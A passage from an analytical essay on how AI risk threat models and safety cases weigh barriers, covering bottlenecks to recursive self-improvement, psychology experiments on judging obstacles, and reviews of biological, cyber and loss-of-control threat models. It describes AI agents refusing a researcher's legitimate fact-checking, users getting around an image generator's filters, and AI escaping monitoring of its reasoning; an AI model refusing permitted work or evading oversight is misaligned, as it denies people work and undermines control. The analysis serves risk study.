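Critics of the bottleneck argument also doubt that the curve can be extended so far. If today's researchers had only a man with an abacus to do their computing, an economist who fitted a complementary CES function would predict that any number of modern chips could speed up AI research only a few times. That prediction is absurd, and the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, much more than research labour has. The objection is a good reason to distrust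 a precise ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high, because a curve that fails over such a range could be wrong in either direction. Whitfill and Wu's data also stop before AI did much of the research, so they measure how well human researchers substitute for compute. AI researchers might be better at choosing small experiments that need little compute, or they might produce more ideas than the available chips can test.

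A bottleneck can stop the feedback loop even without a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers the intermediate case, r = 0, and gives compute about two thirds of the weight, leaving labour a third. This cuts the return on extra researchers about threefold and brings it below 1, the level at which the loop sustains itself. The post proposes experiments to replace some of the guesswork, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams. Random assignment would address the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's study, which is that companies choose their mix of staff and chips for many reasons besides price.

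*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds more barriers to the model. It separates compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models, and includes human labour and data. Running out of any of these can weaken the loop. A forecast based on only one of them may therefore neglect the others, but a longer list brings back the problem of treating every item as strictly necessary.

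*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an exact limit for the case in which some research tasks still need people. If AI can do a fraction α of the tasks, L is human labour and σ (below 1) now measures how well one task substitutes for another, then even unlimited AI can't raise research capacity above

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so when AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is 4 times what the humans could achieve alone. It rises to 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%. The human bottleneck is therefore strong at first and very weak near the end, and automating the last few tasks raises the limit far more than automating the first few. Someone who measured the speed-up at 50% automation would be wrong to assume that the limit would last, because it disappears as AI learns the remaining tasks. The shortage of chips does not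 disappear in this way, because experiments would still need compute after AI had taken over every research job.

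## Experiments on how people judge obstacles

Multiplying conditional probabilities only helps people who can judge each one reasonably well. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people judge obstacles to an outcome, though none of the experiments described here tested anyone who assesses AI risk. The results predict that people will neglect obstacles in some cases and rely on them too much in others, depending largely on whose plan they are judging and which possibilities someone has already listed for them.

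### Planners and observers

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that your own project will go as planned, even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished within two semesters had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by the worst-case date they had given.

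Smaller tasks gave the same pattern. The averages below leave out projects that were still unfinished at the last check.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School project planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other project, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
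| Computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| The same, after recalling similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| The same, after relating those assignments to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

In the 67 usable recordings of students thinking aloud, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go and 3% were about possible obstacles. The students may have considered obstacles more than this suggests, because people can take account of something without mentioning it. Only 4% of the students with the computer assignment mentioned its deadline, yet those who had two weeks predicted 7.9 days on average and those who had one week predicted 3.9. Buehler and colleagues also found no link between what students mentioned and how accurate their predictions were. Similarly, the final estimate in a threat model may reflect a barrier that the model never mentions, so an omission is weaker evidence of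 neglect than it looks.

Most of the students eventually finished. The experiments show people underestimating delay, but are much weaker evidence that people overestimate the chance of ever succeeding.

An analyst who assesses whether a terrorist could complete a laboratory project is judging someone else's work. In the fifth study, observers overestimated how long other students would take to finish the computer assignment. If analysts do the same, they will give obstacles too much weight. Developers who promise to have a safeguard ready before a model's release are planning their own work, so the planning fallacy applies more directly to them and would lead to overreliance on safeguards that arrive late. However, an analyst who writes out an attack step by step may start to think like a planner. Buehler and colleagues suggest that observers rely on a person's record partly because they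 find it hard to picture that person's plan, and a detailed scenario gives the analyst a plan to picture.

### Imagined outcomes and long chains

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that people who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than people who imagined Ford winning did. Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in 1991 and concluded that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. This applies both to someone writing a story about an AI takeover and to someone whose job is to explain why a system is safe.

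In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) warned that, because of this sort of effect, discussing a remote hazard may make it seem more probable whatever the evidence indicates. They cite the biologists who told the public about the remote risk of contamination by organisms made with recombinant DNA, and who soon regretted it as the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. This anecdote shows how public debate can go beyond the evidence, but it doesn't measure how much anyone's estimate changed.

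People also misjudge chains whose steps have known probabilities. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets on drawing coloured marbles, with each marble put back after it was drawn. Most preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to a bet on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. But most preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

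People who judge the overall probability by feel tend to overrate long chains of likely steps and underrate large sets of unlikely routes. The first error leads them to neglect the barriers in an attack that needs seven things to go right. The second leads them to rely too much on seven strong-looking defences, because they underrate the chance that at least one gives way. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint about multiplying stages, because Bar-Hillel's participants knew the probabilities and mostly didn't multiply them.

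### Obstacles that come to mind unprompted

The best experimental evidence against a general tendency to neglect obstacles comes from work on "disablers", Denise Cummins's term for things that can stop a cause from having its usual effect. A typical task gives people a rule, such as that Marilyn's depression will lift if she takes a certain medication, tells them that she is taking it, and asks whether her depression will lift. *Neural correlates of causal power judgments* (Cummins, 2014) reviews experiments in which people spontaneously thought of reasons why the effect might not occur. The more reasons they thought of, the less willing they were to accept the conclusion. This was true of both children and adults. These tasks involve reasoning from cause to effect, as do threat models, where the cause is the AI capability and the effect is the harm.

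Cummins expresses the judgment as

W = B × α / (α + d)

where W is the person's estimate of the chance that the cause will bring about the effect and d is the number of disablers they think of. B represents how far they believe that a mechanism connects the two, and α is a constant, fitted to the data, that sets how steeply the estimate falls. With B = 1 and α = 3, the estimate drops from 100% to 50% as the first three disablers come to mind. Going from four to seven only lowers it from 43% to 30%. In one experiment that Cummins cites, people kept searching for disablers after finding the first, but their answers changed very little after about three. An assessor who reasons this way will give a pathway with ten real barriers hardly more discount than a pathway with three.

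If B is 0, disablers are irrelevant. A sceptic who sees no way for an AI system to cause a catastrophe will give a very low estimate without considering any barriers, so it would be a mistake to call that overreliance.

A rival model by Fernbach and Erb multiplies the chance that each disabler is present by the chance that it works when present. If the disablers are independent, two that are each present half the time and 80% effective leave a success rate of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Three weak ones that each block the effect 2% of the time leave 94%. Cummins's formula, with the same α of 3, gives 60% for the two strong disablers and 50% for the three weak ones, so it wrongly rates success as more likely against the strong disablers. People who judge by Cummins's formula could neglect a short list of strong barriers and rely too much on a long list of weak ones.

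Cummins later found that neither model was quite right. The order in which people thought of disablers mattered, which the rival model doesn't allow for. But later disablers had more influence than earlier ones, the reverse of what her own model predicts, even though people tended to think of the strongest first.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the students devoted 3% of their thoughts to impediments. The most likely explanation is that those students were planning their own work, while Cummins's participants were judging someone else's medication, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

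There is also some evidence that people respond more strongly to signs that a cause produces an effect than to signs that it prevents one, which would make them more likely to neglect inhibiting factors. *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation* (Shou and Smithson, 2015) reviews several such studies. In its first experiment, 73 American adults judged how a fictitious protein switched genes on or off. The average ratings for the two kinds of effect differed little overall, while changing the wording of the question made a substantial difference, which is a good reason not to rely much on the asymmetry.

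### Overlooking other causes

Predictions can also be too low because people forget the other ways in which an effect could come about. If a cause produces the effect with probability c by itself, and everything else produces it with probability a, then independent causes give

P(effect given the cause) = c + a − ca

Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, asked 180 people about 40 cases, such as whether a baby has dark skin given that its mother does. Some participants estimated the probability directly. Others estimated either how likely the stated cause was to produce the effect (c) or how likely the effect was to occur through other causes (a), such as the father's skin color. The estimates of c and a implied an average probability of 81%, but the direct answers averaged 72%. The best predictor of the direct answers was c alone, which suggests that participants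 neglected the other causes.

Experts made the same mistake. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (2010), the pair and Steven Sloman asked 265 mental health practitioners, most of them doctors, how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic. The average answer was 6.9 on a ten-point scale, and 6.8 when the question ruled out every other cause of lethargy. Practitioners who judged how likely a lethargic patient was to have depression did take other causes into account, with an average answer of 5.9, and 6.7 when the question ruled those causes out.

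*Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* summarises further experiments that Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman published in 2011. In one, people who heard that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate were less willing to bet on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives than people who heard nothing. The endorsement was weak evidence in the party's favour, but thinking about it seems to have kept people from considering stronger reasons to expect a win. In the paper's own experiments, participants saw a diagram of the causes and still ignored the alternative causes. They came close to the right answers only when the question stated whether each alternative was present or absent.

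For AI risk, this produces errors in both directions. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of carrying out a cyberattack with its existing tools, and a new model would independently give it a 30% chance. The total risk with the model is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06, or 44%, so the model adds 24 percentage points. An analyst who forgets the existing tools will answer 30%, which understates the total risk and, if the analyst attributes all 30% to the model, overstates the risk it adds.

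### What a list leaves out

The diagrams that engineers use to assess risk can themselves cause errors. One such diagram, the fault tree, shows the ways something can go wrong. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw a version with three of the named branches missing. Each participant then divided 100 failures among the branches they saw.

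College students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". Students who saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches should have put 46.8% there, but they put only 14%. They assigned most of the missing failures to the remaining branches. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience, shown the shorter tree, put 21.5% under "other" when they should have put 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%, though the two groups of mechanics had just 13 and 16 people, so the difference may be partly chance.

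In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place. A safety assessment that omits some of the ways an AI system can fail could therefore make the whole system look safer, even if it includes a line for unknown problems. If the same effect holds for threat models, omitting some of the ways an attack can fail will make the attack look more likely.

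Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: people don't think of the missing causes, aren't sure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the chart to include everything important. Trusting the chart would be fairly reasonable for someone reading an expert's report, and that explanation would put most of the responsibility on the expert.

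Tversky and Koehler offered a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a description gains support when someone "unpacks" it into particular cases. For two competing descriptions, A and B, the judged probability of A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support that each description brings to mind. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. They might have taken the list as a hint, so the researchers also asked people what percentage of couples had a number of children equal to the last digit of their own telephone number. The answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

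Suppose "the attack succeeds" has a support of 2 and "something stops it" has 8, so a reader puts the risk at 20%. A report that describes several separate attack routes might double the first figure, raising the estimate to 4/12, or 33%. With the same facts, a report that lists the safeguards one by one might instead double the second figure, lowering the estimate to 2/18, or 11%. Brenner and Koehler's *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* describes how packing all the alternatives into one leftover category inflates the judged probability of the option described separately. The leftover category is "existing defences" in an alarming report and "residual risk" in a reassuring one.

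Unpacking both sides would bring the example back to 20%, though nothing guarantees that 20% was right to begin with.

The effect has limits. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the branches of a fault tree made little difference, but splitting one branch into two increased its share. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the unpacked examples were and did not find the effect that support theory predicts. But among 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways the missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that he had left it.

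A list of ten different attacks unpacks a danger and may remind readers of routes they had forgotten. Describing one attack in ten steps only adds requirements, so support theory doesn't predict that the extra steps will make people more worried. If they do, the cause is more likely to be the effect Carroll found, that imagining an event makes it seem more likely.

### Reasons against

People are often far too sure of their answers. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time.

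In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Writing down reasons for and against each answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. A second experiment found that writing reasons why the chosen answer might be wrong helped, but writing reasons in its favour didn't. In a threat model, the reasons against are mostly barriers, and in a safety case they are defeaters.

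A related instruction is meant to get people to scrutinize evidence evenly. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people reading research on the death penalty to consider whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite. This made their evaluations less partisan, while telling people to be fair and unbiased did not. A developer could ask the same question about a capability test with a reassuring result, and a campaigner could ask it about a test with an alarming one.

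Incentives and group discussion also affect how optimistic people's time estimates are. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. *The Psychologist* describes a 2005 experiment in which people became more optimistic after discussing their time estimates in a group. The researchers suggested collecting individual forecasts and combining them. This is a reason not to settle the numbers for a threat model or a release schedule in a meeting.

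In the computer assignment experiment, students who only recalled how late they had finished similar work remained too optimistic. The bias disappeared only among those who also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and then described how that might happen. Even in that group, the typical error stayed at about two days, because some predictions were now too late instead of too early. A compulsory paragraph on barriers at the end of a threat model is probably similar to the recall exercise, which did not remove the bias. It would be better to have the author describe how the attack is most likely to fail before giving a probability.

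## What published threat models include and leave out

Published threat models usually mention barriers, but far fewer estimate how strong those barriers are. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) scored seven studies, each about a different way to misuse AI models that anyone can download. By their standard, a study should identify the threat and who would carry it out, and describe the risk and defences that already exist without open models. It should also give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state its uncertainties and assumptions. Only one of the seven studies, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, did all of this clearly.

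Three of the other six studies were marked "absent" for existing defences, and three were marked "partial". These marks make the omission look bigger than it was, because five of the six mentioned at least some defences, including two of those marked "absent". But they included little analysis of how well the defences worked. The phishing study, for example, barely considered how many malicious messages email services already catch. The study of biological attacks mentioned how few researchers have the necessary skills, but left out controls on materials.

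A study of disinformation showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues object that distributing propaganda, which involves running fake accounts and evading moderators, probably costs much more. If writing is a tenth of a campaign's cost, making it free lowers the total by only a tenth.

This is good evidence of neglect in those studies, but weak evidence of neglect across the field. The reviewers chose the studies, one for each kind of misuse, and scored them themselves. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or promote open software, such as EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla, so they may have wanted a high standard of proof from people who warn about open models. But they say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, and with the same framework they found that open models add considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people,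 and that defending against this looks hard.

Their cyber example has held up less well. They judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws. They explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and would invest in using them, and they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding vulnerabilities. The attackers used a closed model, so the case doesn't refute a claim about open ones, but it is a good reason to recheck the assumptions behind the February 2024 judgement before reusing it.

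### Immature evidence about biology

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, asked whether the two main biological threat models were sound and whether anyone had tested them properly. In one, a chatbot gives an attacker information and helps with planning. In the other, specialised AI tools for biology help someone design a more harmful agent.

The review compared four studies of chatbots. The earliest had 9 to 12 students and no comparison with ordinary internet access. A study by the research organisation RAND had 45 participants, one by OpenAI had 100, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with a chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge its significance. For the specialised tools, Peppin and colleagues found no known case of misuse that had caused harm, and they listed formidable barriers in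 skill, equipment and data. They concluded that the research was immature and often speculative, and that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk.

The reassuring conclusion is harder to defend because the research is immature. Suppose AI doubles the share of people who complete a task from 10% to 20%. A trial with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time, so it would usually miss even this large effect. The review also slightly overstates its evidence. According to one caption, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table above it lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

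The review's main recommendation, to analyse the whole chain from intention to release instead of a model's biological knowledge alone, is still good, but much of its evidence is out of date. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses two trials from February 2026 that are much more rigorous than anything the review could draw on. The review also argued that biological tools were mainly a concern in the hands of states and sophisticated users, because using them takes expertise. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several of these tools across a whole workflow. If they do, the expertise needed to run the tools will be a much weaker barrier, though the laboratory work will still have to be done.

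### What companies monitor

The non-profit SaferAI scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and no company published probabilities for its scenarios.

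Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside the model, such as attackers' skills. Meta scored 25% for recognising that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Google DeepMind got the top score of 50% for considering information that doesn't come from testing the model, but one of its examples was its own progress in speeding up AI research, which is a poor measure of the barriers an attacker faces.

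A company that monitors only its own models can miss outside changes that raise or lower the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing the skilled work and a 20% chance of getting past a screening system, for an overall chance of 2%. If a new commercial service raises the chance of completing the work to 40%, the overall chance rises to 8%. If better screening instead lowers the chance of getting past it to 5%, the overall chance falls to 0.5%. The company's test results would be the same in all three cases.

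The frameworks are also vague about the barriers that companies build themselves. No company scored above 10% in SaferAI's ratings for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. None showed that its safeguards were good enough to meet its own thresholds. SaferAI scored written commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's safeguards are weak, since it may have good practices that it hasn't published. A company could also score well and then break its promises. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and Anthropic has replaced its framework since the scoring.

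Some frameworks allow a company to weigh its risk against what competitors have already released. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each of 20 releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the risk ends up 2.65 times as high, though each increase looks small. Measuring every release against a fixed baseline would show the cumulative increase. Better defences could also keep the total down, which is another reason to monitor them.

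Cohere's framework excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves. Cohere's stated reason is that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Peppin and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, used almost the same words about biology. Poor evidence that a danger exists is a reason to do better research, but leaving the danger out of a safety policy on those grounds means relying on barriers that nobody has measured.

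Most companies rely heavily on capability tests. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews hundreds of papers on AI and biosecurity and asks how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. SecureBio, whose tests all the leading AI companies have cited, calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks. Those gains are more worrying than progress on easy questions would be, but the tasks' relevance is still theoretical.

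Turner also ran into one of the barriers himself when he asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because the text discussed misuse and safeguards, and he eventually did the checking by hand. The refusals hindered a legitimate researcher, but they are weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

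### Estimating the barriers to a biological attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research organisation GovAI, is probably the most thorough published attempt to estimate biological barriers. Righetti considers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. Three barriers make such attacks very unlikely today: identifying a suitable pathogen, having the laboratory skills, and planning the operation without being stopped. For each barrier, he proposes a level of AI capability that would indicate it had eroded. The laboratory threshold, for instance, is met if AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the work in a randomised trial. The planning threshold is met if a panel of experts judges AI-assisted plans satisfactory.

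His model multiplies the number of people by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. A sixth parameter covers the number of deaths. If AI crosses the laboratory and planning thresholds and nobody adds new safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

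The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people don't have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and the model assumes that they are much less likely to try. The model therefore quantifies motive as a barrier, which is rare. It also doubles the rate at which people without such a doctorate make an attempt once AI can help them, so the barrier weakens.

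These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for today's risk is 0.02% to 1.4%, so its upper end is above the central estimate for a world with more capable AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% for today and 0.6% with more capable AI. They were reviewing Righetti's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

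In the summary of the model, the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped is the same with and without AI help. This looks odd, because one of the two thresholds concerns planning and avoiding detection. If AI also helped attackers avoid being caught or stopped, the 1.0% estimate would be too low. Readers can notice this only because Righetti published his parameters, and they can change the numbers to see how much it matters.

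### Barriers assumed to last

In *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) took a much more settled view of the barriers. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, and wrote the report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The report describes seven hypothetical cases, from an untrained "dabbler" to a state weapons programme, and names the lack of tacit knowledge, money and equipment as the main barriers for most people.

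They based their assessment of chatbots partly on a conversation with Google's Bard in September 2023. Bard's answers were mostly accurate but too vague, and they judged that it would save a user at most a few hours compared with searching the web. That may well have been a fair description of Bard. But they predicted that better AI was unlikely to make dabblers much more dangerous, except in some limited areas, and that the great majority "will remain hampered" by the same barriers. They didn't say when, or at what level of AI capability, this would stop being true.

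LaLonde and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year, and they expected advances in biotechnology to matter more than advances in AI. Their prediction may have been right so far, given the null result of the laboratory trial with 153 participants, but a conversation with a 2023 chatbot couldn't support a prediction about all its successors.

They made a similar mistake about safeguards, thinking patches and filters might fairly quickly make chatbots less useful to attackers, partly because companies kept control of the code. In the same month, Kapoor and colleagues published a paper on models that companies had already given away. Users had easily got around the filters on one of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion, after its release in 2022.

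OpenAI also described a barrier in permanent terms. Peppin and colleagues quote its 2024 assessment that the o1 models didn't enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes practical laboratory skills that "the models cannot replace". The next year, according to Righetti, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because helping someone learn a skill is different from replacing it. But a test of one family of models can only show what those models fail to do, and the same limit applies to safety cases based on a model's inability. An American government commission on biotechnology was more careful in January 2024, when it began a similar reassurance with "At this time".

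### Cost and defence in cyber threat models

In cybersecurity, many different barriers can be compared by the time, effort or skill they demand of attackers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is AI making the most demanding parts of an attack easy. They used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to involve AI in cyberattacks to help choose seven representative kinds of attack. They then drew on incident records and experts' estimates to help identify the bottlenecks, the phases that demand the most of attackers. They aim to test how far a model reduces the time, effort or skill those phases require.

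Suppose the three phases of an attack cost $10,000, $60,000 and $30,000. An AI system that cuts the cost of the cheapest phase by 90% reduces the total by 9%. Cutting the most expensive phase by 90% reduces the total by 54% and leaves the $30,000 phase as the most expensive. Two systems with equally impressive test results could have very different effects. An assessor also has to redo the analysis after each large drop in cost, because a different phase may now be the most expensive.

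Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 test challenges, including 1 of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mainly letting attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion was reasonable for an early 2025 model, but by November 2025 the espionage campaign that Jackson and colleagues describe had gone well beyond it.

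Their choice of attacks also favours enabling factors. They gave priority to kinds of attack that AI seemed likely to help with. This is sensible for a defender deciding where to look, but it means the results can't show how much easier AI makes the average attack. The 12,000 cases are attempts to use AI, and an attempt is weak evidence that the attacker overcame a barrier.

SaferAI's approach handles existing defences through a baseline, which is the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how a rise in some indicator, such as a benchmark score, would change each component of that risk, such as the number of attackers. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates by drawing many random values from the experts' ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the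 method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

A strong defence lowers the baseline chance of success, so the method can account for it properly. But benchmark scores don't change when companies improve their defences or let them decay, so someone has to update the baseline separately. Otherwise, the model will gradually become out of date.

Jackson and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and find that many depend only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. Some thresholds do include barriers. Magic, an AI coding company, sets one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. One of Meta's scenarios specifies a fully patched company network that requires more than a password to log in. But Meta links this scenario to skill at professional-level hacking challenges, and a model can pass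 many of those without any defender trying to stop it, so the test largely leaves out the defences that the scenario describes.

Jackson and colleagues instead propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. Such a network can account for barriers that fail together. The paper's example is phishing, and it covers countermeasures as well as the help that AI gives attackers. The conditional probabilities are hard to obtain, and a diagram with dozens of guesses can look much more scientific than a single guess while containing little more evidence.

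### Loss of control

Threat models for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, are much less developed. SaferAI found that the companies' median score for measures against this risk was 6%, the lowest in its category. Google DeepMind is one of the few companies to describe a specific barrier, people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning for attempts to get around human control. The company calls its thresholds for this risk exploratory and doesn't tie them to a level of acceptable risk. Carlsmith's six-premise argument includes many more barriers and gives probabilities. But the probabilities come from his own judgement, and no test would show when one of the barriers had failed.

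The table compares his argument with seven other threat models.

| Threat model | Barriers named | Strength estimated | How long they last | What would show them gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti: bioterrorism by individuals | Identifying a pathogen, laboratory skill, planning | Yes, with ranges | Until AI reaches set thresholds | A controlled trial and an expert panel |
| LaLonde and colleagues: AI and biological threats | Skill, money, equipment, data | Mostly in words | Indefinitely for most untrained people | Some relevant advances; yearly review |
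| Rodriguez and colleagues: seven kinds of cyberattack | The costliest phases | Relative costs | Open; regular updates planned | Tests that imply lower costs |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*: nine kinds of cyberattack | The difficulty of each step | Yes, by experts | Depends on benchmark scores | Higher scores |
| Jackson and colleagues: phishing | Countermeasures | Through a proposed network | Revised with new evidence | Changes in measured variables |
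| Meta: cyber thresholds | Patching, login security, cost | Partly | Money may matter less in future | Success at hacking challenges |
| Google DeepMind: loss of control | Monitoring of the model's reasoning | No | Until reasoning escapes monitoring | Effective reasoning that people can't monitor |
| Carlsmith: power-seeking AI | Many, including alignment and society's response | Yes, by judgement | Estimates run to 2070 | No set test |

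All eight threat models name barriers, so the claim that threat models ignore them is too strong. They are weakest on how long the barriers will last. Where they cover this, the answer usually depends on what an AI model can do, which makes sense if AI is the main thing that could remove the barrier. But laboratory services may become cheaper for other reasons, and a government may stop enforcing a rule. Few of these threat models would reflect such a change unless somebody redid the estimates. The eight are also among the more careful examples, so they are weak evidence of how often shorter documents leave barriers out.

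### Whether a threat model has to weigh barriers

A security analyst might object that a threat model is meant to find out what could go wrong so that somebody can prevent it, not to estimate barriers. An analyst who begins with the reasons an attack would fail may stop looking too early. This is a good argument when the task is to think of attacks. A team looking for every way into a network should write down the unlikely ones too, because an attacker needs only one way in.

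Companies and governments also use threat models to set thresholds and choose safeguards, and a list of scenarios isn't enough for either purpose. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. Suppose a team can block only one of two routes that would do equal damage. Each year 1,000 people try the first route and 1 in 1,000 succeeds, while 100 people try the second and 1 in 20 succeeds. Blocking the second route prevents five successful attacks a year, while blocking the first prevents one. If the threat model lists both routes without estimating the barriers to each, the team can't tell from it which one to block.

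Weighing barriers can also help an analyst identify risks. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks because a new AI capability matters most at the step that currently stops attackers. Righetti studied individuals and very small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to change the outcome.

Analysts can be cautious and also estimate probabilities. In all five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of probability. An engineer can require a reactor to survive a pump failure and still estimate how often the pump fails. Similarly, an AI company can design its safeguards as if an attacker already had the laboratory skills, and separately report how likely attackers are to have those skills.

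Secrecy is a better reason to leave estimates of biological barriers out of a published threat model, but it justifies withholding them only from the public. The people who decide whether to release an AI model still need to see them.

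## How safety cases rely on inhibiting factors

A safety case has to show that something will prevent harm, while a threat model only has to show that harm could happen. The conclusion of a safety case therefore depends partly on each barrier it cites. The typical error in safety cases is to rely too much on these barriers, and counting one that doesn't exist can lead a company to release a dangerous system. Leaving a barrier out of a threat model makes the danger look bigger than it is.

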